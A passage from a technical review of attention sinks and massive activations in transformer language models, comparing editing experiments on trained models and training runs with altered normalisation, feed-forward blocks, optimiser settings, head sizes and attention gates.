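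Qwen3 also normalises queries and keys within each head, which reduces the influence of their lengths. *ValueDiff* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2026) lists this design among several that have weaker sinks. In its tests, the first token was a sink in 86 to 90 per cent of heads in Llama 3 models, but in almost none in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS-20B, which modify attention in other ways.

### Sink heads and other heads

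Every head in a layer receives the same normalised vector for the spike token, yet not every head has a sink, so the difference must come from the heads' own matrices. Li and colleagues compared the sink key of each head in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B with the main direction of that head's query matrix, found by singular value decomposition. They also counted how often the dot product between a token's query and the sink key was positive. In heads where the sink key lay close to the main query direction, nearly all these products were positive.

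Alignment alone can't explain this result, because a singular direction has no preferred sign. A query could lie along it and still point directly away from the sink key. The inputs must also have something in common that puts most queries on the same side as the sink key. The share of logits that are positive also doesn't show whether the sink key's logit is larger than those of other keys, since a positive logit can be small.

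Shangwen Sun and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of one sink head and one non-sink head with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional vectors on a flat map. In the sink head, the queries lay closer to the sink keys than to the other keys, while in the non-sink head the two distances were about equal. The maps illustrate the idea well, but t-SNE distorts distances, and attention depends on dot products rather than distances. Measuring the attention logits in each head would give stronger evidence.

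GPT-2 Small offers a closer look at the queries. The model has 768 channels, and the first token's largest entry is in channel 447, at about 3,000. LayerNorm reduces this to about 28, close to the maximum of √768. Row 447 of a head's key matrix then gives the direction in which this channel pushes the first token's key. In plots for two prompts, almost all queries from layer 4 onwards had a positive component along this direction. The keys of later tokens almost all had a negative one. (The next section covers the effect of scaling this channel.)

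The queries can be so similar because they are computed from similar hidden states. The hidden states at two later positions in one prompt had a cosine similarity above 0.5, whereas random vectors with 768 entries would typically have one of about 0.04. The result for Llama 2 7B also requires a common component of this kind.

A second set of plots seems to contradict the first. It used the first token's complete key, and in many heads the queries no longer pointed towards it. In head 0 of layer 7, most of them had a negative dot product with the key. The cause is a bias vector b that GPT-2 adds to every key, which weighs more heavily on the first token's short key than on the others. But the bias has no effect on attention, since

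q·(k + b) = q·k + q·b

and the last term is the same for every key in the row. Softmax cancels it. The sink can therefore have a negative logit and still win, as long as the other logits are lower.

### A spike is not the only route

The geometry explains how a large value can give every head a key that is stable and easy to separate from the others. It doesn't show that a large value is necessary, because softmax only requires a gap in the logits. A BOS token has the same hidden state in every text, with or without a spike, so a head could learn to recognise it directly. The spike makes a bigger difference for ordinary first words and delimiters, whose hidden states would otherwise vary.

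The measurements by Peng and colleagues in the previous section show that trained models do use the direct route. Their two percentages for Llama 3.1 8B with a BOS token imply that about 68 per cent of the heads in the first two of its 32 layers have sinks. At least 36 per cent of the heads in the first layer must therefore have sinks, even if every head in the second layer does. The first attention block runs before any feed-forward block, so sinks in the first layer can't depend on massive activations.

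Without the BOS token, the same calculation gives almost no sinks until the early feed-forward blocks have enlarged the first token's hidden state. This is consistent with the proposed chain, but some other change in those blocks could also be the cause.

Shi and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token, the first token already attracted attention in layer 7, whose attention block runs before the feed-forward block that writes the large values. They suggest that the direction of the token's hidden state had become stable before its size increased.

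A head can also get a fixed key from a parameter instead of a token. Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head, and most attention went to the added key, even in the first layer. GPT-OSS-20B instead gives each head a learned sink logit, which requires no key.

The order in which massive activations and attention sinks appear is limited evidence that one causes the other. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compares the layer where the BOS token's largest entry jumps most with the layer where attention to BOS jumps most. The activation jumped two layers before attention in GPT-2, one layer before in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. We would expect this order if massive activations produced the strongest sinks, but comparing only the largest jumps can miss weaker sinks in earlier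 layers, such as those in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

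## Changing the large values in trained models

If massive activations produce the sink each time a trained model runs, removing them and changing nothing else should make the sink disappear. Removing only these activations is difficult. Researchers have edited block outputs, block inputs, hidden states and weights in trained models, and nearly all of these edits change more than the size of a few values.

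### Leaving out the early write

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues made the most direct edit. In Llama 3 8B, they left the output of the first layer's feed-forward block out of the BOS token's hidden state:

h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output

All other tokens went through the layer as usual. The BOS token's hidden state then stayed at most twice as long as the others, instead of growing to about 100 times their length. The share of heads with a sink at BOS, normally 85 to 100 per cent, fell to zero.

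They also measured how evenly a text's hidden states spread over different directions. If the hidden states are the rows of a matrix with singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, the entropy is

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ,  with pⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The entropy of the token representations is near zero when one direction dominates. It drops to 0.02 in the intact model (the "compression valley" of the paper's title) but stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 when the feed-forward block's write to the BOS token was left out. This difference follows almost entirely from arithmetic. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that if the BOS token's squared length is c times the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, the first direction holds at least c/(c + 1) of the total squared length. For a BOS token 100 times as long as each of 63 others, c is about 159 and the share is at least 99.4 per cent. Shortening the BOS token is bound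 to reduce this dominance, so only the sink result is evidence about attention.

The reported zero applies at every layer, including the first, where the edit can't affect attention because attention runs before the omitted write. Yet measurements by Peng and colleagues imply that at least 36 per cent of first-layer heads have sinks in Llama 3.1 8B, a closely related model. The texts, settings or checkpoints must differ in a way that affects the results.

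In Qwen2 7B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the writes of blocks 8 and 10 (layers 3 and 4 in their count from zero), which are the step-up blocks that Shangwen Sun and colleagues list for its successor, Qwen2.5 7B. In Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues edited block 2, but studies of individual neurons place the main write at block 4. If those studies are right, the edit removed something block 4 needs to make the large write, perhaps the last push towards the trigger direction, rather than the write itself. The spike disappears in either case, but the edit also removes everything else that block 2 writes to the BOS token, and the remaining layers receive a hidden state unlike any in training.

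In a gentler test on Pythia 410M, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues capped the BOS token's largest value at a chosen limit. As they lowered the limit, entropy rose and sinks generally weakened, though less regularly than entropy changed. They also mention that sinks persisted in some models even though the entropy had recovered, so the strong result for Llama 3 8B doesn't hold for every model.

### Sweeping the gating channel

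In Llama 3.2 1B, Mao and colleagues overwrote a single number, channel 894 of the first token's input to the step-up block, and left all other channels and tokens unchanged. They did this for ten natural sentences and measured the sink in the next layer by averaging α(1), the share of attention that the first token receives, over all heads without applying a threshold.

| Value of channel 894 | Sink score |
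|---|---|
| 8.81 (unedited average) | 0.89 |
| 0 | about 0.89 |
| −2.5 | about 0.89 |
| −7.5 and below | about 0.46 |

A score of 0.46 sounds like half a sink, but short texts give high scores even without one. If every token spread its attention evenly over the visible tokens, token t would give the first token 1/t, and the score for a text of n tokens would be

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n

The first token's even share is 0.46 for 5 tokens, 0.37 for 7, 0.29 for 10 and 0.18 for 20. If the sentences had five tokens, the sink would have vanished, but if they had ten, the first token would still receive more than 1.5 times its even share. The small variation between sentences suggests that some preference for the first token remains. The standard deviation stayed below 0.03 throughout the sweep, and even attention would produce so little variation only if the ten sentences had nearly the same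 length.

The result at zero is more surprising, because the square law makes the block's output proportional to the square of channel 894 when that channel is very large, so setting it to zero should remove the massive activations. But other channels also contribute to the gate value of the decisive neuron, number 1417. This value is a·t + b, where t is the value in channel 894, a is the neuron's weight for that channel, and b is the contribution from all the other channels. If the sink collapses roughly where this gate closes, b/a is between 2.5 and 7.5, and the other channels supply between 22 and 46 per cent of the gate value in an unedited run.

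If the neuron's up value has the same offset, we can estimate the spike at t = 0 as 5 to 21 per cent of its usual size of about 400, or 20 to 85. Such a spike is too small to count as a massive activation, but large enough for one entry to begin to dominate a normalised vector. A full sink at zero is therefore compatible with the proposed chain if a spike much smaller than usual is enough to produce it. Mao and colleagues give examples of the block's output at +25, where massive activations appear, and at −25, where they don't, but the output at zero would be more useful.

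### Nine edits to GPT-2

Unlike the Llama models, GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding and a learned bias b_Q to every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in the 124-million-parameter version to an interaction between the two.

Leaving out the scale factor, the score that token i gives token j has four terms:

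(xᵢW_Q)·(xⱼW_K) + (xᵢW_Q)·b_K + b_Q·(xⱼW_K) + b_Q·b_K

The second and fourth terms are the same for every j, so softmax cancels them. The third term doesn't depend on i, so it raises or lowers token j's attention score by the same amount for every i. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that this shift is much larger at the first position than at any other.

Its size comes from the first layer's feed-forward block. They define the effective positional encoding of position j as

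EPEⱼ = FFN(pⱼ) + pⱼ

where pⱼ is the position vector. EPE₁ has extreme values in channels 138, 378 and 447, and the query biases, carried back through the key matrices, are largest in the same channels. Multiplying the two gives the large shift.

They then made nine edits and compared them with an unedited run. They measured the attention that the first position received from tokens 21 to 40 of a 40-token text, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11 and over 300 texts (natural language, mathematics problems and code). If each token's attention were spread evenly over the positions available to it, this average would be 0.034.

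| Edit | Attention to first position | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap the EPE directions of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Swap the raw position directions in the same way | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
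| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Zero the key weights for the three spike channels | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Zero the key weights for three random channels | 0.563 | 100% |

When GPT-2's first token is given the second position's vector, it gets less than an even share of attention, although it still attends only to itself. This isolation, which comes from the causal mask, marks the first token in Llama models but isn't enough to do so in GPT-2. The word at the first position makes no difference.

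The swap of EPE directions is the most informative edit for the question of cause. Let m₁ be the first-layer feed-forward output at position 1, and let u₁ and u₂ be unit vectors along EPE₁ and EPE₂. Ran-Milo and colleagues computed α = m₁·u₁ and replaced

m₁ → m₁ − αu₁ + αu₂

with the mirror-image change at position 2. The first token thus loses its large component in one direction and gains an equally large one in another. Attention to it drops to the level of even attention, so a large hidden state without the right direction doesn't attract attention. They report that the sink moves with the signal.

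The control, which swaps the raw position directions, is weaker than it looks because it moves only the component of m₁ along p₁. If that component is small, the edit hardly changes anything and is bound to be harmless.

Without any feed-forward blocks, the first position in GPT-2 still gets about eight times an even share of attention. No feed-forward block can have written massive activations in this run, so roughly half of GPT-2's sink seems able to form without them. However, removing the blocks changes the hidden states of all tokens, not just the first, and the model hardly works as a language model afterward. Part of the remaining sink may come from heads that behave differently in the intact model.

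Zeroing the key weights for the spike channels also leaves two-thirds of the sink. The spike stays in the hidden state, where it still shrinks all the other channels during normalisation. The first token's key is then little more than the key bias, which is neutral, while most other keys point away from the queries. As the previous section explained, a neutral key can receive the most attention in this case. The spike may therefore support the sink both by pushing the first token's key towards the queries and by suppressing what the other channels contribute to that key. Zeroing the weights removes only the first effect.

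The same reasoning predicts what happens when one scales channel 447 in the hidden state. Suppose it holds 3,000 and all the other channels together have a length of 300. Ignoring the subtraction of the mean, LayerNorm gives:

| Channel 447 multiplied by | Its normalised value | Normalised length of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 27.6 |

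Reducing this channel also enlarges the others after normalization. Halving it should barely affect the sink, but a hundredfold reduction makes the rest of the vector ten times as long, so the heads' keys then depend on channels that had little effect on them before.

Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks arise through different circuits in different architectures. Each part of the GPT-2 circuit is missing from some model that still has sinks. For example, many models have no query bias, and others have no position vectors.

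### Rotating hidden states

A hidden state can be rotated without changing its length. Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, using Llama-AVSR, a model built on Llama 3.2 3B that transcribes speech from sound and lip movements. Fine-tuning had given the model extra sinks in the middle of the input, at tokens with little meaning, such as the markers around the audio. From layer 2 onwards, these tokens' hidden states pointed in nearly the same direction as the BOS token's.

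They replaced the hidden state hᵢ of such a token with

‖hᵢ‖ · h_f / ‖h_f‖

where h_f is the hidden state of the nearest token that isn't a sink. In their example, this removed both the sinks and the massive activations at positions 20 and 21. When they turned the ordinary token at position 10 towards the BOS direction instead, it developed both.

The edit preserves length only when it is applied. An ordinary token turned towards BOS still has an ordinary length, so any value in the hundreds must come from a later feed-forward block. The rotation probably gave the step-up block an input in the trigger direction, and the rest of the chain followed. The mask interventions described earlier act at the same point in the chain. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports a variant in which forcing a token at position 8, 16 or 32 to attend only to itself strengthened the sink there in five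 models. All of these interventions show that an early change produces both massive activations and attention sinks, but this would also happen if the two were separate effects of that change.

### Edits judged by the model's predictions

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models", the 2024 paper that introduced the term, reported the first such tests, on Llama 2 7B and 13B. The tests overwrote the few massive activations in one hidden state and let the rest of the model run normally. Setting these values to zero made the models break down, but setting each to its average over many texts hardly changed performance. The models evidently depend on the values but not on their variation from text to text, as one would expect of a fixed bias. The tests measured prediction quality, so they don't show directly what happened to the attention sinks.

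Cancedda used the same kind of measure with better controls. In Llama 2 13B, filtering only the first token's hidden state produced a high prediction error. The error fell in one step once the filter let through the darkest five per cent of the spectrum. As a control, Cancedda swapped the filtered part of every hidden state with the corresponding part from another text. The first token, BOS, has the same hidden state in every text, so the swap disturbed every token except the first, and the step disappeared. The dark directions therefore matter mainly at the first token.

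Removing other directions does much less harm. Keeping the dark directions but filtering out 25 per cent of the spectrum after layer 12 raised the average loss only from 2.47 to 2.74, or perplexity from about 11.8 to 15.5. When Cancedda filtered out the dark directions after layer 3, the model wrote repetitive text. Cancedda suggests that attention heads copy too much from earlier tokens when they have no sink. This is plausible, but a model damaged in other ways can also become repetitive.

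Shi and colleagues set out to weaken attention sinks without removing them, and did so by masking the channels of the attention input with the largest RMSNorm gains, starting at the layer where massive activations emerge. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, masking at a rate of 0.1 without further training raised the average score on five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9. The gain is small, but it shows that weakening a model's sinks need not harm it. The masking changes only what the attention block receives, so the large values stay in the hidden state. The masked channels needn't be the spike channels, because the RMSNorm gain can be small there, as it seems to be for channel 2533 in Llama 2 7B.

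### Bringing the sink back without the large values

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* provides the most direct counter-evidence. After massive activations are entirely suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector recovers the attention sinks.

The paper explains this with a theory of token mixing, according to which sinks and massive activations limit two different kinds of mixing. Sinks suppress mixing among the ordinary tokens, while massive activations suppress mixing between the sink token and the ordinary tokens. We can see why both would be needed by writing a head's output for a later token as

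o = a·v_s + (1 − a)·u

where a is the attention weight on the sink, v_s is the sink's value vector and u is the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. With a = 0.9, the other tokens contribute only a tenth of their usual amount. But nine-tenths of the output now comes from v_s. If the first token were an ordinary word with an ordinary value vector, the head would copy that word's content into every later token.

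A massive activation can prevent this. After normalisation, the first token's vector is nearly the same in every text, so its value vector depends on only a few rows of the value matrix, and training can make the result short. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows why short is what a head needs if it is to do nothing. When all the attention goes to the sink, the output is v_s itself, so the head has no effect only if v_s is zero. If the sink receives a share 1 − ε, the other value vectors have length at most V, and the output may be no longer than δ, then the triangle inequality gives

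‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

For ε = 0.1, V = 1 and δ = 0.1, the sink's value vector can have a length of at most 0.22.

On this account, massive activations serve to suppress the sink's value vector, so removing that vector by hand has the same effect. The theory also covers substitutes that a model is trained with, such as learned key and value biases, gates and extra normalisation, which the next section discusses.

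In a trained model, removing the first token's value vector can change attention weights only through the hidden states that reach later layers, because the weights within a layer depend only on queries and keys. Later tokens no longer receive the first token's content, which keeps their queries closer to normal. The first token attends only to itself, so it receives nothing from the edited attention blocks and its hidden state changes less from layer to layer. Either effect could restore the match between queries and the sink key.

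This offers a second explanation for what happened in Llama 3 8B. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues left out the early write, the first token may have lost the key that attracts attention, or its value vector may have become an ordinary one that spread into the later tokens and disrupted their queries. Massive activations would be a cause of the sink in both cases, but in the second, anything else that keeps the value vector close to zero could replace them. Leaving out the early write and setting the BOS token's value vectors to zero in the same run would show which explanation is right for that model.

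The value vector may have other roles besides silencing. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, *Contribution Weights* (2026) scaled the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30, the layers with sinks, and perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank. The sink's value vectors tended to point against those of the other tokens, so they cancel small contributions from weakly attended tokens. In the formula above, with a = 0.9, a sink value of −u/9 would cancel the head's output, while a value of zero would leave a tenth of u. An edit that recovers the sinks by removing the value vector could therefore restore the attention pattern but not everything the sink does.

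### Size or direction

Chen and colleagues object that editing feed-forward outputs or activations in trained models often changes both the magnitude and the direction of a hidden state, which makes it hard to isolate the cause. This objection applies to most of the edits above.

| Edit | Length of the hidden state | Direction the attention block receives | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the early write (Llama 3 8B) | falls at least 50-fold | changes | gone |
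| Set channel 894 to −7.5 or below (Llama 3.2 1B) | falls | changes | score falls from 0.89 to 0.46 |
| Swap EPE directions (GPT-2) | about the same | changes | 6% of original |
| Rotate towards an ordinary token (Llama-AVSR) | the same at first | changes | gone |
| Mask high-gain channels (Qwen3-4B) | the same | changes | weaker |

The sink also shrinks when the length stays the same, so direction matters in its own right. The direction changes in every row of the table, so the table doesn't show the effect of changing the length alone.

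Rescaling the first token's hidden state before a single attention block doesn't change the queries, keys or attention weights, because RMSNorm removes the length. Over many layers, however, the length has an indirect effect. Later blocks add their outputs without rescaling them, so a large value keeps the hidden state pointing in nearly the same direction. Suppose the hidden state has a length of 2,900, and the middle layers together add a vector of length 200 at right angles to it. This turns it by about 4 degrees. If we first shrink the hidden state to a length of 29, the same addition turns it by about 82 degrees, and the fixed direction is lost.

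To test whether size itself matters, an edit must therefore shrink the later additions to the first token's hidden state as well as the state itself. After the early blocks create the massive activations, the edit would divide both the hidden state and every later block's output to that token by 100. Each later block and the final normalisation before the prediction would then receive a vector with the same direction as before, so the sinks and the predictions would be unchanged, even though the largest entry would be about 25 instead of 2,500. This means that sinks in a pre-norm model require the spike channels to dominate the first token's vector through the middle layers, but don't require large absolute values. When blocks write outputs of ordinary size, a very large value is a simple way to keep those channels dominant.

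It is still unclear which path the dominant direction works through, but copying keys and values separately could test this. An experimenter would run Llama 3 8B unedited and store the BOS token's keys and values in every layer. They would then run the model again without the early write, replacing the new keys, the new values, or both with the stored ones. If the stored keys alone bring the sinks back, massive activations cause sinks through the proposed chain. If the stored values are enough, massive activations mainly keep the first token's content out of the other tokens, according to the token-mixing theory.

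## Training models in which the two separate

Editing a trained model disturbs computations that the rest of its weights depend on. Training a new model with one part of the design changed avoids this problem, because all the weights can adapt. It also shows whether a model can learn to form sinks without massive activations, or the reverse.

### The baseline run

Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained about 40 models to try to separate massive activations from attention sinks. Their baseline has the dimensions of Llama 2 7B and was trained on DCLM, a public collection of web text. On text from another collection, C4, it had a perplexity of 10.1, a sink ratio of 46.0 per cent and a largest activation of 3,818. In the other runs, they changed one group of settings at a time.

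The main text of the March 2026 preprint gives the amount of training as 100 billion tokens, but its list of settings gives 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which makes 10 billion. The step count is probably the mistake, because the list also includes a warm-up of 2,000 steps, during which the learning rate rises to its full value. That would be 40 per cent of a 5,000-step run but a more usual 4 per cent of a 50,000-step run. The comparisons between designs hold either way, as long as the runs used the same number of tokens.

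The baseline's sink ratio is only half the 92 per cent that Gu and colleagues measured in Llama 2 7B, so these experiments describe models fairly early in training. The preprint gives one result per design, without repeat runs from different random starting weights, so a difference of one or two percentage points in the sink ratio means little.

### Changing the normalisation

If large values build up because nothing limits what a block can write, such a limit should prevent them. Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm to each block's output:

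H(i+1) = H(i) + RMSNorm(F(RMSNorm(H(i))))

A variant normalises only the queries and keys on the input side, not the whole block input. DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that squashes each entry separately, where α, γ and β are learned:

DynamicTanh(h) = γ ⊙ tanh(αh) + β

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
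| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All three altered models predict text at least as well as the baseline and still have sinks, although their largest activations are 7 to 42 times smaller. Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks don't require massive activations.

The sandwich result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the proposed chain needs a spike that dominates the first token's hidden state, but not necessarily one in the thousands. If two otherwise unrelated tokens share a spike of 520 and their other entries are around 0.5, their normalised vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.996. The sinks in this model could therefore form the same way they do in a standard one.

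Even a spike of 92 would give a cosine of 0.89 under the same assumption, so the variant doesn't clearly break the chain either. Shangwen Sun and colleagues take the variant's small spike as confirmation that models produce spikes mainly to influence queries and keys. But the variant also makes spikes more harmful, because without normalisation of the whole input, an entry in the thousands would reach the value matrix at full size.

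DynamicTanh provides the best evidence because it doesn't divide by the length of the vector, so a large entry can't shrink the others. With α = 0.5 and equal gains, an entry of 153 becomes 1 and an entry of 0.5 becomes 0.24. If the vector has one spike of 153 and about 4,000 entries of 0.5, the spike supplies only 0.4 per cent of the squared length after DynamicTanh, compared with 96 per cent after RMSNorm. Unless the learned gain for the spike channel is very large, this model must distinguish its first token from the others in some other way. It has the highest sink ratio of the four models, which Shangwen Sun and colleagues attribute to unidentified "alternative strategies".

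A set of small GPT-2 training runs separates size from dominance more directly. Each layer replaced the BOS token's hidden state with its own learned vector after the feed-forward block. Later tokens still gave BOS substantial attention, even though the entries of its hidden state stayed between −3 and 3, compared with a value of about 3,000 in the published GPT-2. However, the learned vectors were sparse, so LayerNorm could turn them into much the same input that a massive activation produces. Because every layer replaced the hidden state, the outputs of earlier blocks couldn't dilute this sparse pattern.

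This is close to the test proposed at the end of the previous section, and it shows, as predicted, that a sink can form without any large values in the hidden state. It doesn't show that a sink can form without a few dominant channels. The runs also can't be used to judge how well such a model performs, because the ordinary GPT-2 runs broke down after about 8 billion tokens, possibly due to a programming error.

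### Other feed-forward designs

The quadratic amplification described earlier depends on SwiGLU's product of two linear functions. To test whether massive activations can form without it, Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained models with three other designs. One used the older GELU block, which has two matrices with a smooth threshold function between them. Another replaced the feed-forward block with a single linear map. The third replaced the feed-forward blocks with additional attention blocks.

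| Feed-forward design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| GELU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Single linear map | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

Massive activations appeared in all four models, so they don't require SwiGLU or even a feed-forward block. The large value arises in a single step in the SwiGLU and GELU models but builds up over several layers in the other two.

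The maximum size of a block's output helps explain this difference. If a linear map stretches its normalised input, of length 64, by at most a factor σ, its output has length at most 64σ. The same limit applies to an attention block acting on the first token, where it is also linear. A SwiGLU channel with dominant eigenvalue λ can output up to 4,096λ. If σ and λ are both 2.5, the limits are 160 and 10,240. The output of a GELU block scales with the weights of two matrices, so moderately large weights in both can produce a large value in one step, even though GELU doesn't square its input.

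All three alternatives have higher sink ratios than SwiGLU, even though two of them have spikes less than a fifth as large. Strong sinks therefore do not require a single large write early in the network, which only some feed-forward designs produce.

### Learning rate, weight decay and training length

Shangwen Sun and colleagues also varied the settings of the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each step, and β₂ controls how long the size of past gradients affects later updates.

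| Setting | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Learning rate ÷ 4 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate ÷ 2 | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| Learning rate × 2 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate × 4 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Constant learning rate after warm-up | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
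| β₂ = 0.9 instead of 0.95 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| β₂ = 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| Twice as many tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

They conclude that the sink ratio indicates how well training went, while the size of the largest activation varies mostly independently of it. The learning-rate runs don't fit the second claim, because the sink ratio and the largest activation have a correlation of 0.97 across the five learning rates. The two separate only in other runs, most clearly when training lasts twice as long, which raises the sink ratio and halves the largest activation, and when weight decay is off, which lowers the sink ratio and triples the largest activation. The first claim also has an exception, since the run with a constant learning rate has one of the highest sink ratios but a rather poor perplexity.

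In the run without weight decay, the spike grew without adding sinks, as expected when a spike of 3,818 already dominates the normalised vector. The run therefore can't show whether sinks would remain without the spike. It also complicates the account in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), which attributes the growth of massive activations to weight decay.

### Loss on long contexts only

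Shangwen Sun and colleagues produced the widest separation in the opposite direction by restricting the training loss to a range of positions. A language model normally learns from its prediction at every position, including those where it has seen only a few tokens.

| Positions that count | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
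| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

When early positions didn't count, few heads had sinks, even though the largest activations reached ten times their usual size. Large activations are therefore not sufficient for sinks. The queries must also point towards the key that the large activation produces, and it seems they rarely do in these models.

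Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly serve short-range prediction, because a head can put its attention on the first token when it should ignore distant text. Their measurement leaves this uncertain, because they computed the sink ratio on 64-token sequences in every run, and the last four models in the table were not trained to make good predictions within the first 1,000 tokens. These models still use early tokens as context for later ones, but the attention patterns of early tokens may be a poor guide to attention at position 3,000. Measuring attention from tokens in the trained range would show whether the sinks disappeared or formed only later in the text.

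A much smaller experiment also linked sinks to which positions the loss covers. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained eight-layer models of about one million parameters to retrieve a value planted in a sequence of symbols. The first token received 31.6 per cent of the attention when the loss covered every position and 4.9 per cent when it covered only the final answer. The models retrieved the value about equally well either way. The largest activation also fell, from 74.9 to 26.2. Restricting the loss thus weakened the sinks in both experiments but had opposite effects on the large activations.

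### Smaller attention heads

Some changes to the attention block weaken both massive activations and attention sinks. In the 7B models, Shangwen Sun and colleagues kept 32 heads and reduced the length of each head's queries and keys.

| Head dimension | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 64 | 10.3 | 37.7% | 2,112 |
| 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
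| 16 | 10.8 | 9.8% | 315 |
| 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

Their explanation is that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink key apart from all the other keys. Smaller heads also reduce the total capacity of the attention block, so a second series of models used more heads as the head dimension fell. With 512 heads of dimension 8, the sink ratio was 11.0 per cent and the largest activation was 1,205. With 16 heads of dimension 256, they were 52.1 per cent and 3,429. Changing only the number of heads had a smaller effect on sinks, and eight heads of dimension 128 still gave a ratio of 37.1 per cent.

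The model with 512 small heads has a larger spike than the one with 32 heads of dimension 32 (1,205 against 829) but fewer sinks (11.0 against 27.9 per cent). So a spike in a token's hidden state does little to create a sink if the heads can't separate that token's key from the others.

Reducing the head dimension in these runs made the largest activation 13 times smaller, even though head dimension has no direct effect on what a feed-forward block can output. Something about how the heads use attention must therefore affect the growth of large values during training, as Chen and colleagues argue in their gradient-based account.

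### Gates on the attention output

A gate gives a head with nothing useful to add a way to stay silent without a sink. It multiplies the head's output o by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's normalised hidden state x:

o′ = o ⊙ σ(x W_g),  σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the gate is almost closed, the head contributes almost nothing, wherever its attention goes.

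Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared gates in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token. They measured the average attention to the first token rather than the sink ratio, and they averaged each layer's largest activation over the layers.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
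|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Separate for every channel of every head | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One number per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Never below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The gates in the second and third rows nearly eliminate both massive activations and attention sinks. A gate on the value vectors reduces the largest activation more than eightfold, but the first token keeps almost two-thirds of the attention it receives without the gate. Qiu and colleagues conclude from this result and the shared gate's that sinks don't require massive activations.

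The results with the value gate also suggest what massive activations do in a standard model. According to the token-mixing theory described in the previous section, they keep the sink's value vector from spreading the first token's content. A gate on the value vectors can do this directly, because the model computes the gate from the token that supplies the value and can close it for the first token. If the theory is right, adding the gate should shrink the massive activations but leave the sink in place, which is roughly what happened. However, an average of 125 may still be enough for a few channels to dominate, so this sink could have formed the same way as in a standard model.

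Shangwen Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison in their dense 7B models:

| What controls the gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, one gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Hidden state, one gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Hidden state, one gate per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
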